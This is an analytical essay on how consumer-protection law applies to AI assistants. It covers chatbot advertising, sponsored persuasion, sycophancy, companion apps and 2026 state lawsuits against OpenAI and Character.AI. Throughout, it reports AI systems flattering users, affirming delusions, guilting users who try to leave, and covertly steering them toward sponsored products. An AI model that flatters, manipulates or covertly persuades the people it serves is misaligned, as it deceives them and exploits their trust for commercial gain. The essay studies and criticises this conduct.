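People follow such recommendations too. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), participants chose an e-book from a real catalogue, using either a traditional search page or a chatbot. The researchers selected sponsored titles at random and instructed some of the chatbots to persuade participants to pick them. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) reports that, among the study's 2,012 participants, persuasion in conversation led substantially more people to choose sponsored books than placement in search results did. But when the researchers offered a dollar in exchange for the book, the share of people who kept it did not fall significantly.

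That second result would help a company accused of unfairness, because it suggests that people who were steered did not value their book any less. It would not help much against a claim of deception, which requires no injury. A result about free e-books is also a poor guide to loans or flights, where the sponsored option may cost the user hundreds of dollars more.

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in early 2026 for adult US users on its free and cheapest paid plans. The ads could appear below a response, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI begins testing ads in ChatGPT in the US*. OpenAI promises in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* that ads do not influence answers, and that it labels them and separates them visually. It chooses them by matching advertisers with the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the user's past interactions with ads.

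ChatGPT's ads have changed repeatedly. In June the label went from "Sponsored" to "Ad" and moved from the top left of the box to the right side (Search Engine Roundtable, *ChatGPT Ads Drops Sponsored Label For Ad Label*, 2026). By August OpenAI allowed some health and finance ads, and Southern counted four rule changes since March (*OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*, 2026). In October Schoon described a test of ads that appear while the user waits for a reply (*ChatGPT is adding new ads*, 2026).

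A label under the answer removes the most obvious deception if people notice it, but they may not. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) reports an experiment with 179 people in which almost half of those who received a disclosure noticed no advertising in a chatbot's replies. Those ads were written into the text, so the finding is stronger evidence against that format than against ads in a separate box.

OpenAI's promise about its answers is an express claim, and an enforcer could test it by asking the same questions with and without a relevant advertiser. But even if the promise is true, the company can profit from confusion. For example, a user might wrongly believe that her home insurance has lapsed, get an answer that fails to correct her, and see an ad for a new policy below it. If she buys the policy, she pays for insurance she already has, even though the ad was honest and clearly labelled.

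In September 2026, OpenAI announced the format that departs most clearly from ads in separate boxes. Its *Reimagining advertising with AI* describes tests of Sponsored Agents, which users can start talking to after clicking an ad. This is more transparent than a hidden commission because the user has chosen to talk to a business. But she may continue to treat the new agent as the adviser she was just talking to, so one label at the start may not be enough for a long conversation.

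In *The Limits of Artificial Companionship*, Figueroa (2026) argues for a stricter rule in companion chats. He would ban undisclosed promotion in emotional or relational exchanges, because people enter them looking for care or reassurance and do not expect a sales pitch. In one of his examples, a companion responds to a user's low self-esteem with sympathy and then recommends a beauty product in the same tone. Each sale might be small, but he thinks the total harm across users is substantial and that advertising also damages the conversation itself.

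He compares this with a practice that ROSCA was meant to stop. After buying an airline ticket, a shopper accepts what looks like an add-on from the airline, but doing so sends her card details to another company. In both cases, the seller benefits because the customer does not realise she has moved from one kind of exchange to another.

The proposal adds little to US law as a rule against hidden advertising, since a paid recommendation disguised as a friend's advice likely already counts as deceptive. Figueroa's reasoning would also support a ban on labelled advertising in these chats, because a label does not restore the setting he wants to protect. Such a ban would go well beyond the current tests, and many users might prefer a free companion with ads to a paid one. Figueroa also acknowledges that companion apps had not yet fully adopted such advertising, so he is arguing about a risk more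 than a record of harm.

### Putting a figure on the confusion

The numbers in this example are invented. In one year, 100,000 customers ask the assistant at Omar's bank about overdraft cover. Of these, 70,000 understand the fee and 30,000 share Omar's belief that the first week is free. Customers who enrol pay an average of $70 a year.

| Customers | Number | Share who enrol | Enrolments | Paid per year |
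|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understand the fee | 70,000 | 10% | 7,000 | $490,000 |
| Misunderstand it | 30,000 | 40% | 12,000 | $840,000 |
| The same 30,000, if they had understood | 30,000 | 10% | 3,000 | $210,000 |

The confusion therefore produces 9,000 extra enrolments and brings the bank $630,000, nearly half of the $1.33 million it earns from these customers.

The calculation assumes that the confused customers would have enrolled at the same rate as the others if they had understood the fee. That may be wrong, because people who are often short of money might both want the cover more and have less time to read about it. The bank could test this by having the assistant correct a random half of the confused customers. If 15% of those customers still enrolled, the extra enrolments would fall to 7,500 and the gain to $525,000.

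To show deception, an enforcer does not have to prove the $630,000. The difference between 10% and 40% is more useful because it shows that the fee matters to customers' decisions. The enforcer still has to connect the false belief to something the bank said or left out. This is fairly easy if the assistant told customers that the first week was free, or answered messages containing that mistake without correcting it.

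Under the unfairness test, the sum counts as injury, but the cover has some value. If it saved some of the 9,000 from a missed rent payment, the enforcer has to weigh that benefit against the fees. The bank's revenue does not count as a benefit to consumers. The bank would argue that customers could have read the fee schedule, but that argument is weak for customers who asked its assistant and came away with the wrong idea.

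For abusiveness, the bank's windfall is the $630,000. It excludes the other $700,000, even though $210,000 of that came from confused customers. The advantage looks unreasonable because the assistant could detect the customer's mistake and correct it in one sentence, but enrolled the customer instead.

Refunds are difficult because nobody can tell which 9,000 of the 12,000 confused customers enrolled by mistake. A court could order the bank to refund all 12,000, which would cost $840,000, or divide the $630,000 among them at $52.50 each. It could also let each customer choose between a refund and keeping the cover.

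### If the assistant could not have noticed

Suppose instead that none of the 30,000 mentioned the free week when they asked the assistant to turn on the cover, and that the bank learned of their mistake from a survey a year later. The windfall is still $630,000, because the calculation does not depend on what the assistant knew.

The legal result depends mostly on whether the assistant stated the fee. If it enrolled people without mentioning that each covered payment costs $35, it left out a price any customer would want to know. The claims of deception and unfairness would still be strong, and the bank could hardly call its advantage reasonable after keeping the price out of the conversation. The bank could have prevented confusion by stating the fee, without needing to detect which customers were confused.

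If the assistant told every customer the price in plain words before enrolling them, the bank would have a good defence to all three claims. The message was accurate, customers had the information they needed to avoid the fee, and the bank had no reason to think they had misunderstood. An enforcer would not need to prove intent to show abusiveness, but "taking unreasonable advantage" is an awkward description of a company that stated its price clearly and saw no sign of a mistake. The claim would be even weaker in Kansas, where courts consider what a supplier knew or had reason to know.

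The bank can use this defence only until it learns of the problem. Complaints and refund requests from thousands of customers make the confusion obvious, even though a single chat may show no sign of it. Once the survey shows that 30% of customers expect a free week, the bank can add a sentence telling them there isn't one. If it doesn't change the script and collects another $630,000 the next year, it can no longer say it had no way of knowing.

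## Judging flattery and emotional attachment

Praise is harder to check against the facts than Omar's belief about overdraft fees. An assistant can flatter its users without saying anything false, many users enjoy the flattery, and the company often gains their time and loyalty instead of an immediate payment. Emotional attachment poses similar problems, since a person may value a companion chatbot and still spend more time or money on it than they intended.

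### How flattery affects users

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 language models endorsed users' past or planned actions 49% more often, on average, than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had voted that the writer of each selected post was in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. The models also endorsed 47% of the harmful acts that users described, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document.

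A forum can misjudge a quarrel, and in a sample chosen this way any disagreement with the forum looks like flattery. But the result held when paid online workers judged the quarrels instead. A bigger limitation is the age of the models, which included GPT-4o. Newer models have long since overtaken it, so these rates are weak evidence about the assistants people use now.

The second half of the study, on how flattery affects people, should go out of date more slowly. In two experiments, about 1,600 Americans imagined themselves in one of the forum's quarrels and read a reply that either supported them or told them they were wrong. In a third, 800 people discussed one of their own real quarrels with a model that did one or the other. After eight rounds of chat, those with the flattering model were about 25% more convinced that they were in the right and about 10% less willing to apologise or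 otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers more highly, trusted it more, and were about 13% more inclined to use it again.

The researchers also analysed letters that participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel. Of those who had received criticism, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received support.

When participants believed that a reply came from an AI instead of a person, they trusted it less, but it influenced their judgment just as much, so labeling replies as "AI" is a poor remedy for flattery. Participants also often described the flattering model as "objective", "fair" or "honest", which suggests that they mistook agreement for an independent assessment.

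A company's lawyers would point out that the study compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral reply, so some of the difference may come from the criticism rather than the flattery. The 13% is also a difference in ratings, so it does not mean that 13% more people would come back.

### The update OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users too much. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against the company quotes OpenAI's first explanation, which was that the model had "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous".

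OpenAI gave a fuller account on 2 May, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believed this had weakened other training that limited flattery. The results of the company's usual tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead with the release, which it later called the wrong decision.

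The post helps OpenAI by describing the flattery as an accident that the company corrected quickly. But it also establishes a date by which OpenAI knew about the problem. In a letter to the industry, state attorneys general (2025) noted that OpenAI had acknowledged that such behaviour could raise safety concerns about mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour. Any company that made the same mistake after May 2025, not just OpenAI, would struggle to call it unforeseeable.

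The episode also shows why customer satisfaction is a weak defence. Users in OpenAI's trial liked the version the company soon had to withdraw, just as shoppers in an A/B test can appear to prefer a screen that confuses them.

### Companion chatbots that resist a goodbye

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp studied 1,200 user farewells across six popular companion apps. In roughly 40% of them, the chatbot used an emotional tactic to keep the user talking, such as inducing guilt, hinting at something the user would miss, or writing as if it were physically holding them back. One of the six, a wellness app, used no such tactics, so a company can evidently build a companion app without them.

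The researchers then tried these tactics on 3,300 American adults. The tactics increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times, but people normally do very little after saying goodbye, so even a large multiple can mean a few minutes. More important for the law, people stayed out of curiosity or anger, not enjoyment. This weakens the argument that people who stay longer lose nothing because they are enjoying themselves. The tactics also made people more likely to say they would stop using the app, so a company that uses them may lose customers in the long run.

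In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, to explain how they make money from users' engagement with their companion chatbots and how they measure harm, particularly to children. The orders are part of an industry study, so they do not accuse anyone of breaking the law. But the answers could provide evidence an enforcer would need on whether companies profit from users' attachment and whether they know when it becomes harmful.

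### What the attorneys general asked for

The attorneys general sent their letter to 13 AI companies on 9 December 2025. *Attorney General Brenna Bird Continues Fight to Protect Children*, from the Iowa Attorney General, lists signatories from 42 states and territories. The letter defines sycophancy as a model's single-minded pursuit of human approval, including by "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". This definition covers more than flattery. If a man is furious with his sister and an assistant agrees that she deserves the cruel email he has drafted, the reply is sycophantic even if it never praises him.

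In the letter, the attorneys general also object to "delusional" outputs, which they define as outputs that are false or likely to mislead, including those in which the software presents itself as human. This definition resembles the legal test for deception, but it doesn't require that the output be material or likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. An assistant's output would be "delusional" if it gave the wrong year for a battle, though an attorney general would be unlikely to sue over that.

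The attorneys general call both kinds of output dark patterns, citing DarkBench, a test of language models for manipulative behaviour. An enforcer who uses this label still has to show that the conduct was deceptive or unfair. The label also fits some flattery badly, since a compliment on someone's spelling may not steer them into any choice.

The letter makes 16 demands, which the companies were to accept by 16 January 2026. They include:

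- testing models for harmful sycophancy before release, and recalling products if the company cannot stop it;
- keeping a warning permanently visible on the screen where users type;
- telling users if they have received potentially harmful sycophantic answers;
- separating decisions about revenue from decisions about safety;
- allowing independent audits, and naming executives who are responsible for the problem.

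The demand about revenue is the most useful for the tests in consumer law because it addresses the company's reason for tolerating flattery. The permanent warning is less promising. It might protect a company from a claim of deception, but participants in the *Science* study were no less susceptible when they knew they were reading AI output. A warning about flattery itself might work better, but that experiment did not test one.

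The attorneys general wrote that companies "may" be violating laws on deceptive and unfair practices, defective products and children's privacy. On 12 June 2026 New York's attorney general, Letitia James, served OpenAI with a subpoena on behalf of 42 states. The subpoena covers sycophancy, how the company keeps users engaged, and how ChatGPT treats minors and older people, according to Harvey's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (2026). OpenAI said it was cooperating and took the concerns seriously, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026).

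### Florida's lawsuit

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Its complaint also names the chief executive, Sam Altman. Much of the complaint concerns violence, suicide and children. Four of the ten counts rely on the state's consumer statute, alleging unfair practices, unconscionable practices, deceptive practices, and the unlawful collection of data from children under 13. The other six counts include negligence, defective design and public nuisance.

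Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to affirm whatever users say, because longer conversations bring in training data and paid subscriptions. His evidence includes a *Washington Post* analysis of 47,000 conversations, in which ChatGPT told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no". That ratio is weak evidence by itself, because the right answer to many questions is yes, and his complaint includes no estimate of how often a careful adviser would have agreed.

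The case of Allan Brooks, a Canadian, is better evidence. According to the complaint, ChatGPT convinced him over several weeks that his mathematical ideas had broken modern cryptography. When he asked whether it was only role-playing, it assured him it was not. It also told him he would need the paid version to develop his theory further, and he bought it immediately. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, examined the chat logs and found ChatGPT had agreed with Brooks in 86% of their exchanges and flattered him in 91%.

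If those facts are right, the upgrade is the easiest part of the story to fit into consumer law. The customer paid because the assistant made a false claim about what its paid version could do for them, so nobody would have to decide when praise becomes excessive.

The complaint treats flattery more as background than as an offence in itself, and its lists of unlawful acts don't name sycophancy. The closest items are false claims to have human emotions and features that promote "compulsive, prolonged, and unhealthy use". A court could rule for Florida on age checks or safety advertising without deciding whether flattery is unlawful.

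Florida's unfairness claim has an advantage over a federal one because the state's courts still use the older definition, which covers practices that offend public policy and are "immoral, unethical, oppressive, unscrupulous or substantially injurious to consumers". The complaint also pleads the federal three-part test, but on the third part it argues that the dangers outweigh any benefit of using ChatGPT. Few judges are likely to accept that about a product that millions of people use for ordinary tasks. It would be easier to argue that the harm of affirming delusions outweighs the benefit of affirming them, because there is almost no benefit.

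The count on unconscionable practices is weaker. According to the complaint, Florida law requires both a lack of meaningful choice and contract terms that unreasonably favour one side. Users have to accept OpenAI's terms as written, which may satisfy the first requirement. For the second, the complaint cites missing safeguards and misleading statements about safety, but neither is a contract term.

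Florida can seek up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. A violation is wilful if the company knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive, so Florida does not have to prove that anyone at OpenAI meant to flatter users into dependence. OpenAI's posts about GPT-4o are likely to be important evidence of what the company knew or should have known.

### The later state lawsuits

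On 14 October 2026, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), they allege that the company made ChatGPT agreeable so that users would trust it, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping users plan attacks. The states are suing under their own general consumer laws, but this allegation is close to the reliance ground of abusiveness. They want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026).

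Iowa's petition focuses on missing warnings and restrictions, especially for minors. According to *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (Opsahl, 2026), the petition cites false medical advice and replies that encouraged violence or self-harm. These are more serious than flattery and easier to prove, because an enforcer can compare a false medical answer with the medical facts.

Kansas's ban on unconscionable practices is better suited to judging flattery than Florida's, because Kansas courts can consider a consumer's infirmity or ignorance without finding an unfair contract term. A person who tells an assistant that he hears voices has arguably given the company "reason to know" under the statute, although possibly no employee read the message, as with the pensioner.

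A Kansas bill would have banned training a chatbot to simulate human relationships or form emotional bonds with users, according to Kelley Drye's *State AGs and Consumer Protection*. It never got beyond a committee hearing in February 2026. OpenAI could argue that nobody would have proposed the bill if existing law already covered such conduct. But the attorney general's office described the bill as an addition to already broad powers, with tougher penalties.

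OpenAI's public response to the eight lawsuits focused mostly on young users. It said it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system could be perfect, and that states should adopt policies for the whole industry rather than for one company. In August it had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger safeguards and parental controls. Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that all the incidents in the lawsuits may predate that version, and that the watchdog group Common Sense Media found some of the new protections did not work as intended.

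Later improvements do not excuse an earlier violation, but they affect what a court might order for the future. The improvements do little for adults such as Brooks, whose claims do not depend on age.

A judge may not decide for some time whether any of this conduct is unlawful. Meta settled similar claims about social media with nearly every state in August 2026 for $18 billion. If OpenAI also settles, the states may win large changes without a ruling on flattery.

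### Character.AI and its conversations

Kentucky had already sued Character Technologies in January 2026. The company runs Character.AI, where users chat with invented personalities, some of which present themselves as therapists or doctors. Attorney General Russell Coleman alleges that the product "preys upon children's inability to distinguish between real and artificial 'friends'", according to Kentucky Lantern's *Kentucky attorney general’s lawsuit says AI company ‘preys’ on youth* (2026). He asked the court to bar the company from deceptive and unfair practices in designing and promoting the product. The suit also alleges that the company failed to check ages and obtain parents' consent, and it seeks damages, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Kentucky Attorney General Files Lawsuit Against Character AI*.

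Coleman's allegation would fit a ban on abusive practices well, because a child who cannot tell whether a friend is real cannot easily protect his own interests. Kentucky has to use the older terms instead. The deception test at least lets a court consider how an ordinary child would understand a character that claims to have feelings, if the company aimed the character at children.

Character Technologies later went bankrupt. Forty attorneys general filed a notice in the proceedings on 14 October 2026. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), the company holds users' private conversations about their mental health, relationships and emotional struggles. The attorneys general want any sale to protect this information. They also worry that a buyer could reverse the company's voluntary limits on minors'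 use.

The bankruptcy shows that a company can gain more than subscription fees from users' attachment. People tell a trusted companion things that have commercial value, and the company still holds those records when it runs out of money. A buyer could use the records to work out which users are lonely and what they respond to.

### Comparing three kinds of flattery

Three hypothetical users of one general-purpose assistant are all in New York, where the ban on abusive practices covers every kind of business. Carl asks the assistant what it thinks of his clumsy poem, and it calls the poem beautiful. The woman with the restaurant plan asks whether investing her savings, say $80,000, would be sound, and the assistant encourages her despite serious faults in the plan. When Paul writes that strangers are sending him messages through number plates and that he has barely slept for a week, the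 assistant tells him that he has noticed something real.

| Test | Carl's poem | The restaurant plan | Paul's delusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | No, because the praise is an opinion | Probably, because she asked for an assessment | Probably, but the company can dispute that a reasonable person would believe it |
| Unfairness | No, because he has lost nothing | Uncertain, because she could have taken other advice | Probably, because he risks serious harm and is badly placed to avoid it |
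| Abusiveness | No, because any advantage is small and ordinary | Only if the company profited from her trust | Probably, once the company has reason to know |

### The poem

Tastes in poetry differ, and Carl may have wanted encouragement more than criticism. The company gains a little goodwill, as it would from any pleasant product. He might use the assistant less if he knew that it praised everyone's poems, so part of that goodwill depends on his misunderstanding. But the ban covers only unreasonable advantage, and a law against such small kindnesses would also prohibit the compliments that most hairdressers give their customers.

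The result changes if the assistant also makes a factual claim or tries to sell something. Suppose a printing company offers to publish the poem in a book for $900, and Carl asks the assistant whether magazine editors would accept the poem. If the assistant says that editors would compete for it, Carl may reasonably take that prediction as informed. If the assistant adds that a gift like his deserves the paid plan, the case becomes similar to the pensioner's, except that Carl has no mistaken belief about the free version for the assistant's company to exploit.

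The company's promises matter too. If it advertises a writing coach that gives "brutally honest" feedback, the same praise makes the advertisement false, and the FTC would only have to show that the coach gave nearly every poem high marks.

### The restaurant plan

The woman asked whether the plan was sound, so she would reasonably take the assistant's encouragement as an assessment. She did not know that the assistant responds more favorably to a user's own plan than to a stranger's. An enforcer could prove this by submitting the same plan many times, sometimes as the user's own and sometimes as a stranger's.

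An unfairness claim is less certain to succeed. Her loss would be substantial, but the company would argue that many restaurants fail and that she might have opened hers anyway. It would also argue that anyone investing her life savings can be expected to consult an accountant or at least a friend. The *Science* study partly counters that second argument, since people who took the flattering model for an objective adviser had little reason to consult anyone else. An enforcer would have a better case if the company had told customers that they no longer needed a second opinion.

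Abusiveness depends on what the company gained from her trust. It received her subscription fees and perhaps more of her time, but not her savings. The CFPB's broad reading of "advantage" would cover these gains, but an enforcer would still have to show that the flattery was connected to them.

A company's own tests could establish that connection. In an invented example, a company with a million subscribers who each pay $20 a month tries three versions of its assistant for a month.

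| Version | Subscribers who stay | Extra revenue compared with the first version |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral tone, candid advice | 900,000 | – |
| Warm tone, candid advice | 912,000 | $240,000 |
| Warm tone, advice that favours the user's view | 920,000 | $400,000 |

An enforcer should not challenge the $240,000 that comes from the warm tone, because customers are entitled to prefer a friendly product. In the *Science* study, a warm tone did not significantly change how people judged their quarrels. The remaining $160,000 comes from telling people what they want to hear. If the company sees these results and releases the third version, it has chosen to earn that money from users who think they are getting honest advice.

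Without such a test, the claim is much weaker, because an enforcer would have trouble showing how many subscribers the flattery kept. This gives companies a reason not to run the test. The attorneys general have demanded testing before release, which would help because a company that had to measure flattery could not avoid learning about it.

### The delusion

In Paul's case, the assistant confirmed a false statement of fact. The company would argue that no reasonable person believes strangers communicate with him through number plates. But the assistant wrote its answer for Paul, so a court might follow the land-sales case and judge the answer by its likely effect on someone in his condition. The attorneys general also wrote that such outputs have harmed people with no earlier vulnerability. If that is true, it is harder to dismiss the belief as one that only a few unreasonable people would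 form.

The claim of unfairness is easier to make. A serious risk to health counts as substantial injury, and confirming delusions has hardly any benefits to offset that risk. Paul is also less able than other users to avoid the harm, because his condition affects the judgment he would need to recognise it. If the assistant has 100 million users and one in 100,000 has a conversation like his, that is 1,000 people.

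To show abusiveness, an enforcer would argue that Paul could not protect his own interests. The company gains from his long conversations and from any upgrade he buys to continue them. It also matters whether anyone had reason to know he was vulnerable. Paul mentioned his belief and his lack of sleep, and a current language model can detect that combination. The company may not have known about Paul, but after the GPT-4o episode and the letter of December 2025, it could hardly deny knowing that such users existed.

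The assistant should not treat every strange message as a symptom. A novelist may want dialogue for a character with Paul's belief, and a healthy person may simply have an unusual theory. Telling all such users to see a doctor would annoy many and help few, and that burden counts under the unfairness test. But the assistant can stop agreeing with Paul without diagnosing him. It could tell him that it sees no evidence of messages, point out that a week without sleep can affect anyone's thinking, and suggest that he speak to someone he trusts.

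The users' own wishes therefore matter to different degrees in the three cases. Carl may well be happy with praise even if he knows it is generous. The woman wants encouragement but presumably wants to keep her savings more. Paul wants someone to believe him and may be furious if the assistant does not, but giving him what he asks for could put him in danger.

### Attachment and the attempt to leave

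Companion chatbots complicate this because customers pay for attachment. Suppose the widower who talks to Maya has always known that she is software and pays $15 a month because the conversations comfort him. Nobody has deceived him about what Maya is, and he has suffered no obvious injury.

The CFPB's windfall question doesn't help much with companion apps, because any such app would earn very little from people who never became attached. If that were enough to make an app abusive, all of them would be, including those that lonely people find useful. An enforcer has to look instead at how the company uses the attachment once it exists.

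The clearest abuses occur when the user tries to leave or to spend less. If the widower says goodnight and Maya begs him not to leave her alone in the dark, the company is using his affection to overcome a decision he has already made. The harm from one such evening is small, and a court might not call it substantial. If Maya makes the same plea when he tries to cancel, and if it works, he loses whatever he goes on paying, as Ruth did. The company will also have difficulty justifying the plea.

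The user may know that Maya cannot be lonely and still feel guilty, much as people cry at films. A company could defend itself against a claim of deception by arguing that he had no false belief. That is a poor defence against a claim of abusiveness, because the company profited from a feeling he could not easily control. The law does not settle whether difficulty controlling a feeling counts as an inability to protect his interests.

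Suppose the company notices which customers talk to Maya every night and raises their fee from $15 to $40, while new customers still pay $15. The regular users cannot take Maya or her memory of their conversations to a competitor. The company told no lies and disclosed the increase in advance, so the ban on deception would not apply. It would say that anyone who dislikes the new price can leave, but it charges these customers more because leaving would hurt them, which is close to what the CFPB meant by using a weakness to gain leverage. The company would be in a much better position if it charged everyone the same price and let customers take their conversations with them.

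## Judging persuasion

Persuasion is harder to judge than confusion or flattery because honest selling depends on it. A pushy but truthful salesman usually breaks no consumer law, and a customer who changes her mind after hearing a good argument may be better off. But a true argument can exploit a customer, for instance if the seller chose it because she is frightened, or if she thinks it comes from an adviser on her side.

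The law even allows some exaggeration. Puffery is praise so vague or inflated that no reasonable buyer relies on it, such as a café's claim to serve the best coffee in the world. In 2000 a federal appeals court held that the Papa John's slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." by itself was puffery. The slogan became misleading when the chain combined it with advertisements comparing its sauce and dough with those of Pizza Hut. Pizza Hut still lost because it had not shown that the claim affected what customers bought.

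An AI assistant can easily go beyond puffery. "You'll love the paid plan" is ordinary sales talk, but "the paid plan suits someone who writes as much as you do" is a claim about one customer, and the company has the records to check it. Puffery is tolerable only because buyers know a seller is talking and discount the praise. They have no reason to discount it if they believe the assistant works for them.

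### What makes influence manipulative

None of the three federal tests mentions manipulation, so an enforcer has to translate the idea into legal terms. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, notes that definitions of manipulation differ between medicine, politics and law, though most involve changing someone's decision through deception or trickery.

On one account, manipulation bypasses a person's reason. Simon (2026) writes in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that persuasion gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, while manipulation avoids that process by deceiving them. This account fits the ban on deception and the part of the abusiveness test that covers interference with a customer's understanding, since a customer can't reason properly about a fee she hasn't seen. But reason and emotion are hard to separate, since a photograph of a burnt-out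 kitchen, for example, may be the quickest way to explain why a smoke alarm is worth having.

Another account defines manipulation as hidden influence. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum developed it for online services, and a 2026 report on companion chatbots by BEUC, a European consumer group, and SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique, a university law clinic, draws on their work. In law, hiding who pays for a recommendation can be a deceptive omission and can also abuse a user's reasonable reliance. But the account does not explain open pressure. When Maya begs the widower not to leave, he can see what she is asking for, and he may stay anyway.

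Manipulation can also mean exploiting a weakness, which is close to the ban on taking unreasonable advantage of people who cannot protect their own interests. The word "unreasonable" is needed because the idea would otherwise cover ordinary sales to people in a weak position. A plumber who repairs a burst pipe is selling to someone in a weak position, but most people would object only if he tripled his price because of it.

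An enforcer does not have to decide which account is correct, because the legal tests are alternatives. The accounts still help identify what is wrong with a particular sale, and so which test to use.

### How well AI persuades

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI trying to persuade them, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who helped choose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat about something unrelated did, and the AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

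In a later experiment, professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm moved opinion by 6.9 points, and the AI moved it 5.9 points more than they did. In the final experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, for which the firm had raised money for years. The canvassers increased the average donation by about 7p and the AI by about 21p.

The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it provides. It made about 37 checkable claims in each conversation. When the researchers limited it to the length and speed of human messages, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than debaters they had coached. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. Participants were poor at noticing falsehoods, so a company should not count on its customers to catch an assistant's false claims.

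The AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 five to ten months later, and its effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. This is reassuring about politics but less so about sales, because a seller needs the customer to stay persuaded only until she pays. However, the effect may be weaker on shoppers, who can leave whenever they like, than on participants who had signed up for a paid study.

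### Whether concealment makes persuasion stronger

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used an ordinary chatbot. Another used a chatbot that covertly argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The third used the ordinary chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

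Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while one open conversation moved it by 0.36. These effects are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively, on a yes-or-no question about the policy.

The covert chatbot had to wait for the topic to come up, which may not have happened often, while the open conversation was devoted to persuasion, so this result does not show that secrecy weakens an argument. A shopping assistant would have many more opportunities to persuade, because its users come to talk about products.

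The e-book experiment in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* is a closer comparison. A fifth of the books were sponsored, so people choosing at random would pick a sponsored one 20% of the time. The detection score in the table is the average accuracy of participants' guesses about which books the system had promoted. Anyone who noticed no promotion scored zero.

| How participants chose a book | Picked a sponsored book | Detection score |
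|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The instruction to hide the persuasion made it less effective but harder to notice. The warning and labels roughly doubled the detection score but did not significantly reduce the share of people who chose a sponsored book. An auditor therefore has to measure separately how well an assistant persuades and how openly it does so.

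Some disclosures do weaken persuasion. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults discuss a policy with a campaign's chatbot. The chatbot moved their opinions by 12.6 points without a notice and by 13.1 points with a prominent "AI-generated" label. When the notice also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the order to hide its goal, the shift fell to 6.3 points.

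The AI label probably failed because nearly everyone already knew they were talking to software. The reason the fuller notice worked better than the warning in the e-book study is less clear. The notice revealed the chatbot's aim, its method and its instruction to conceal both, and the experiment cannot show which of these mattered.

### Why a large effect does not prove manipulation

A test that ruled out any assistant with a large effect on people's beliefs would also rule out assistants that persuade with good arguments. *Just the Facts* (2026) tested chatbots that argue against conspiracy theories. One version was not told to persuade and only supplied relevant facts and counterarguments. It reduced belief by about 12 points on average, and its effect was not detectably weaker than that of a chatbot told to persuade. A version told to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument reduced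 belief much less.

A large effect also doesn't show that the argument was sound. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model. The model argued either for or against the theory, and could substantially raise or lower belief in it. Instructing the model to provide only accurate information made it much worse at promoting the conspiracy, so developers have a simple way to prevent some of the harm.

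Accuracy is not enough either. In the e-book study, the models rarely invented facts about the sponsored books. They more often added warnings to their descriptions of the other books or described them briefly and flatly, and those two techniques were the strongest predictors that someone would choose a sponsored book. A reviewer who checked only for falsehoods could easily miss them. A better test would compare how the assistant describes the same book when it is sponsored and when it is not.

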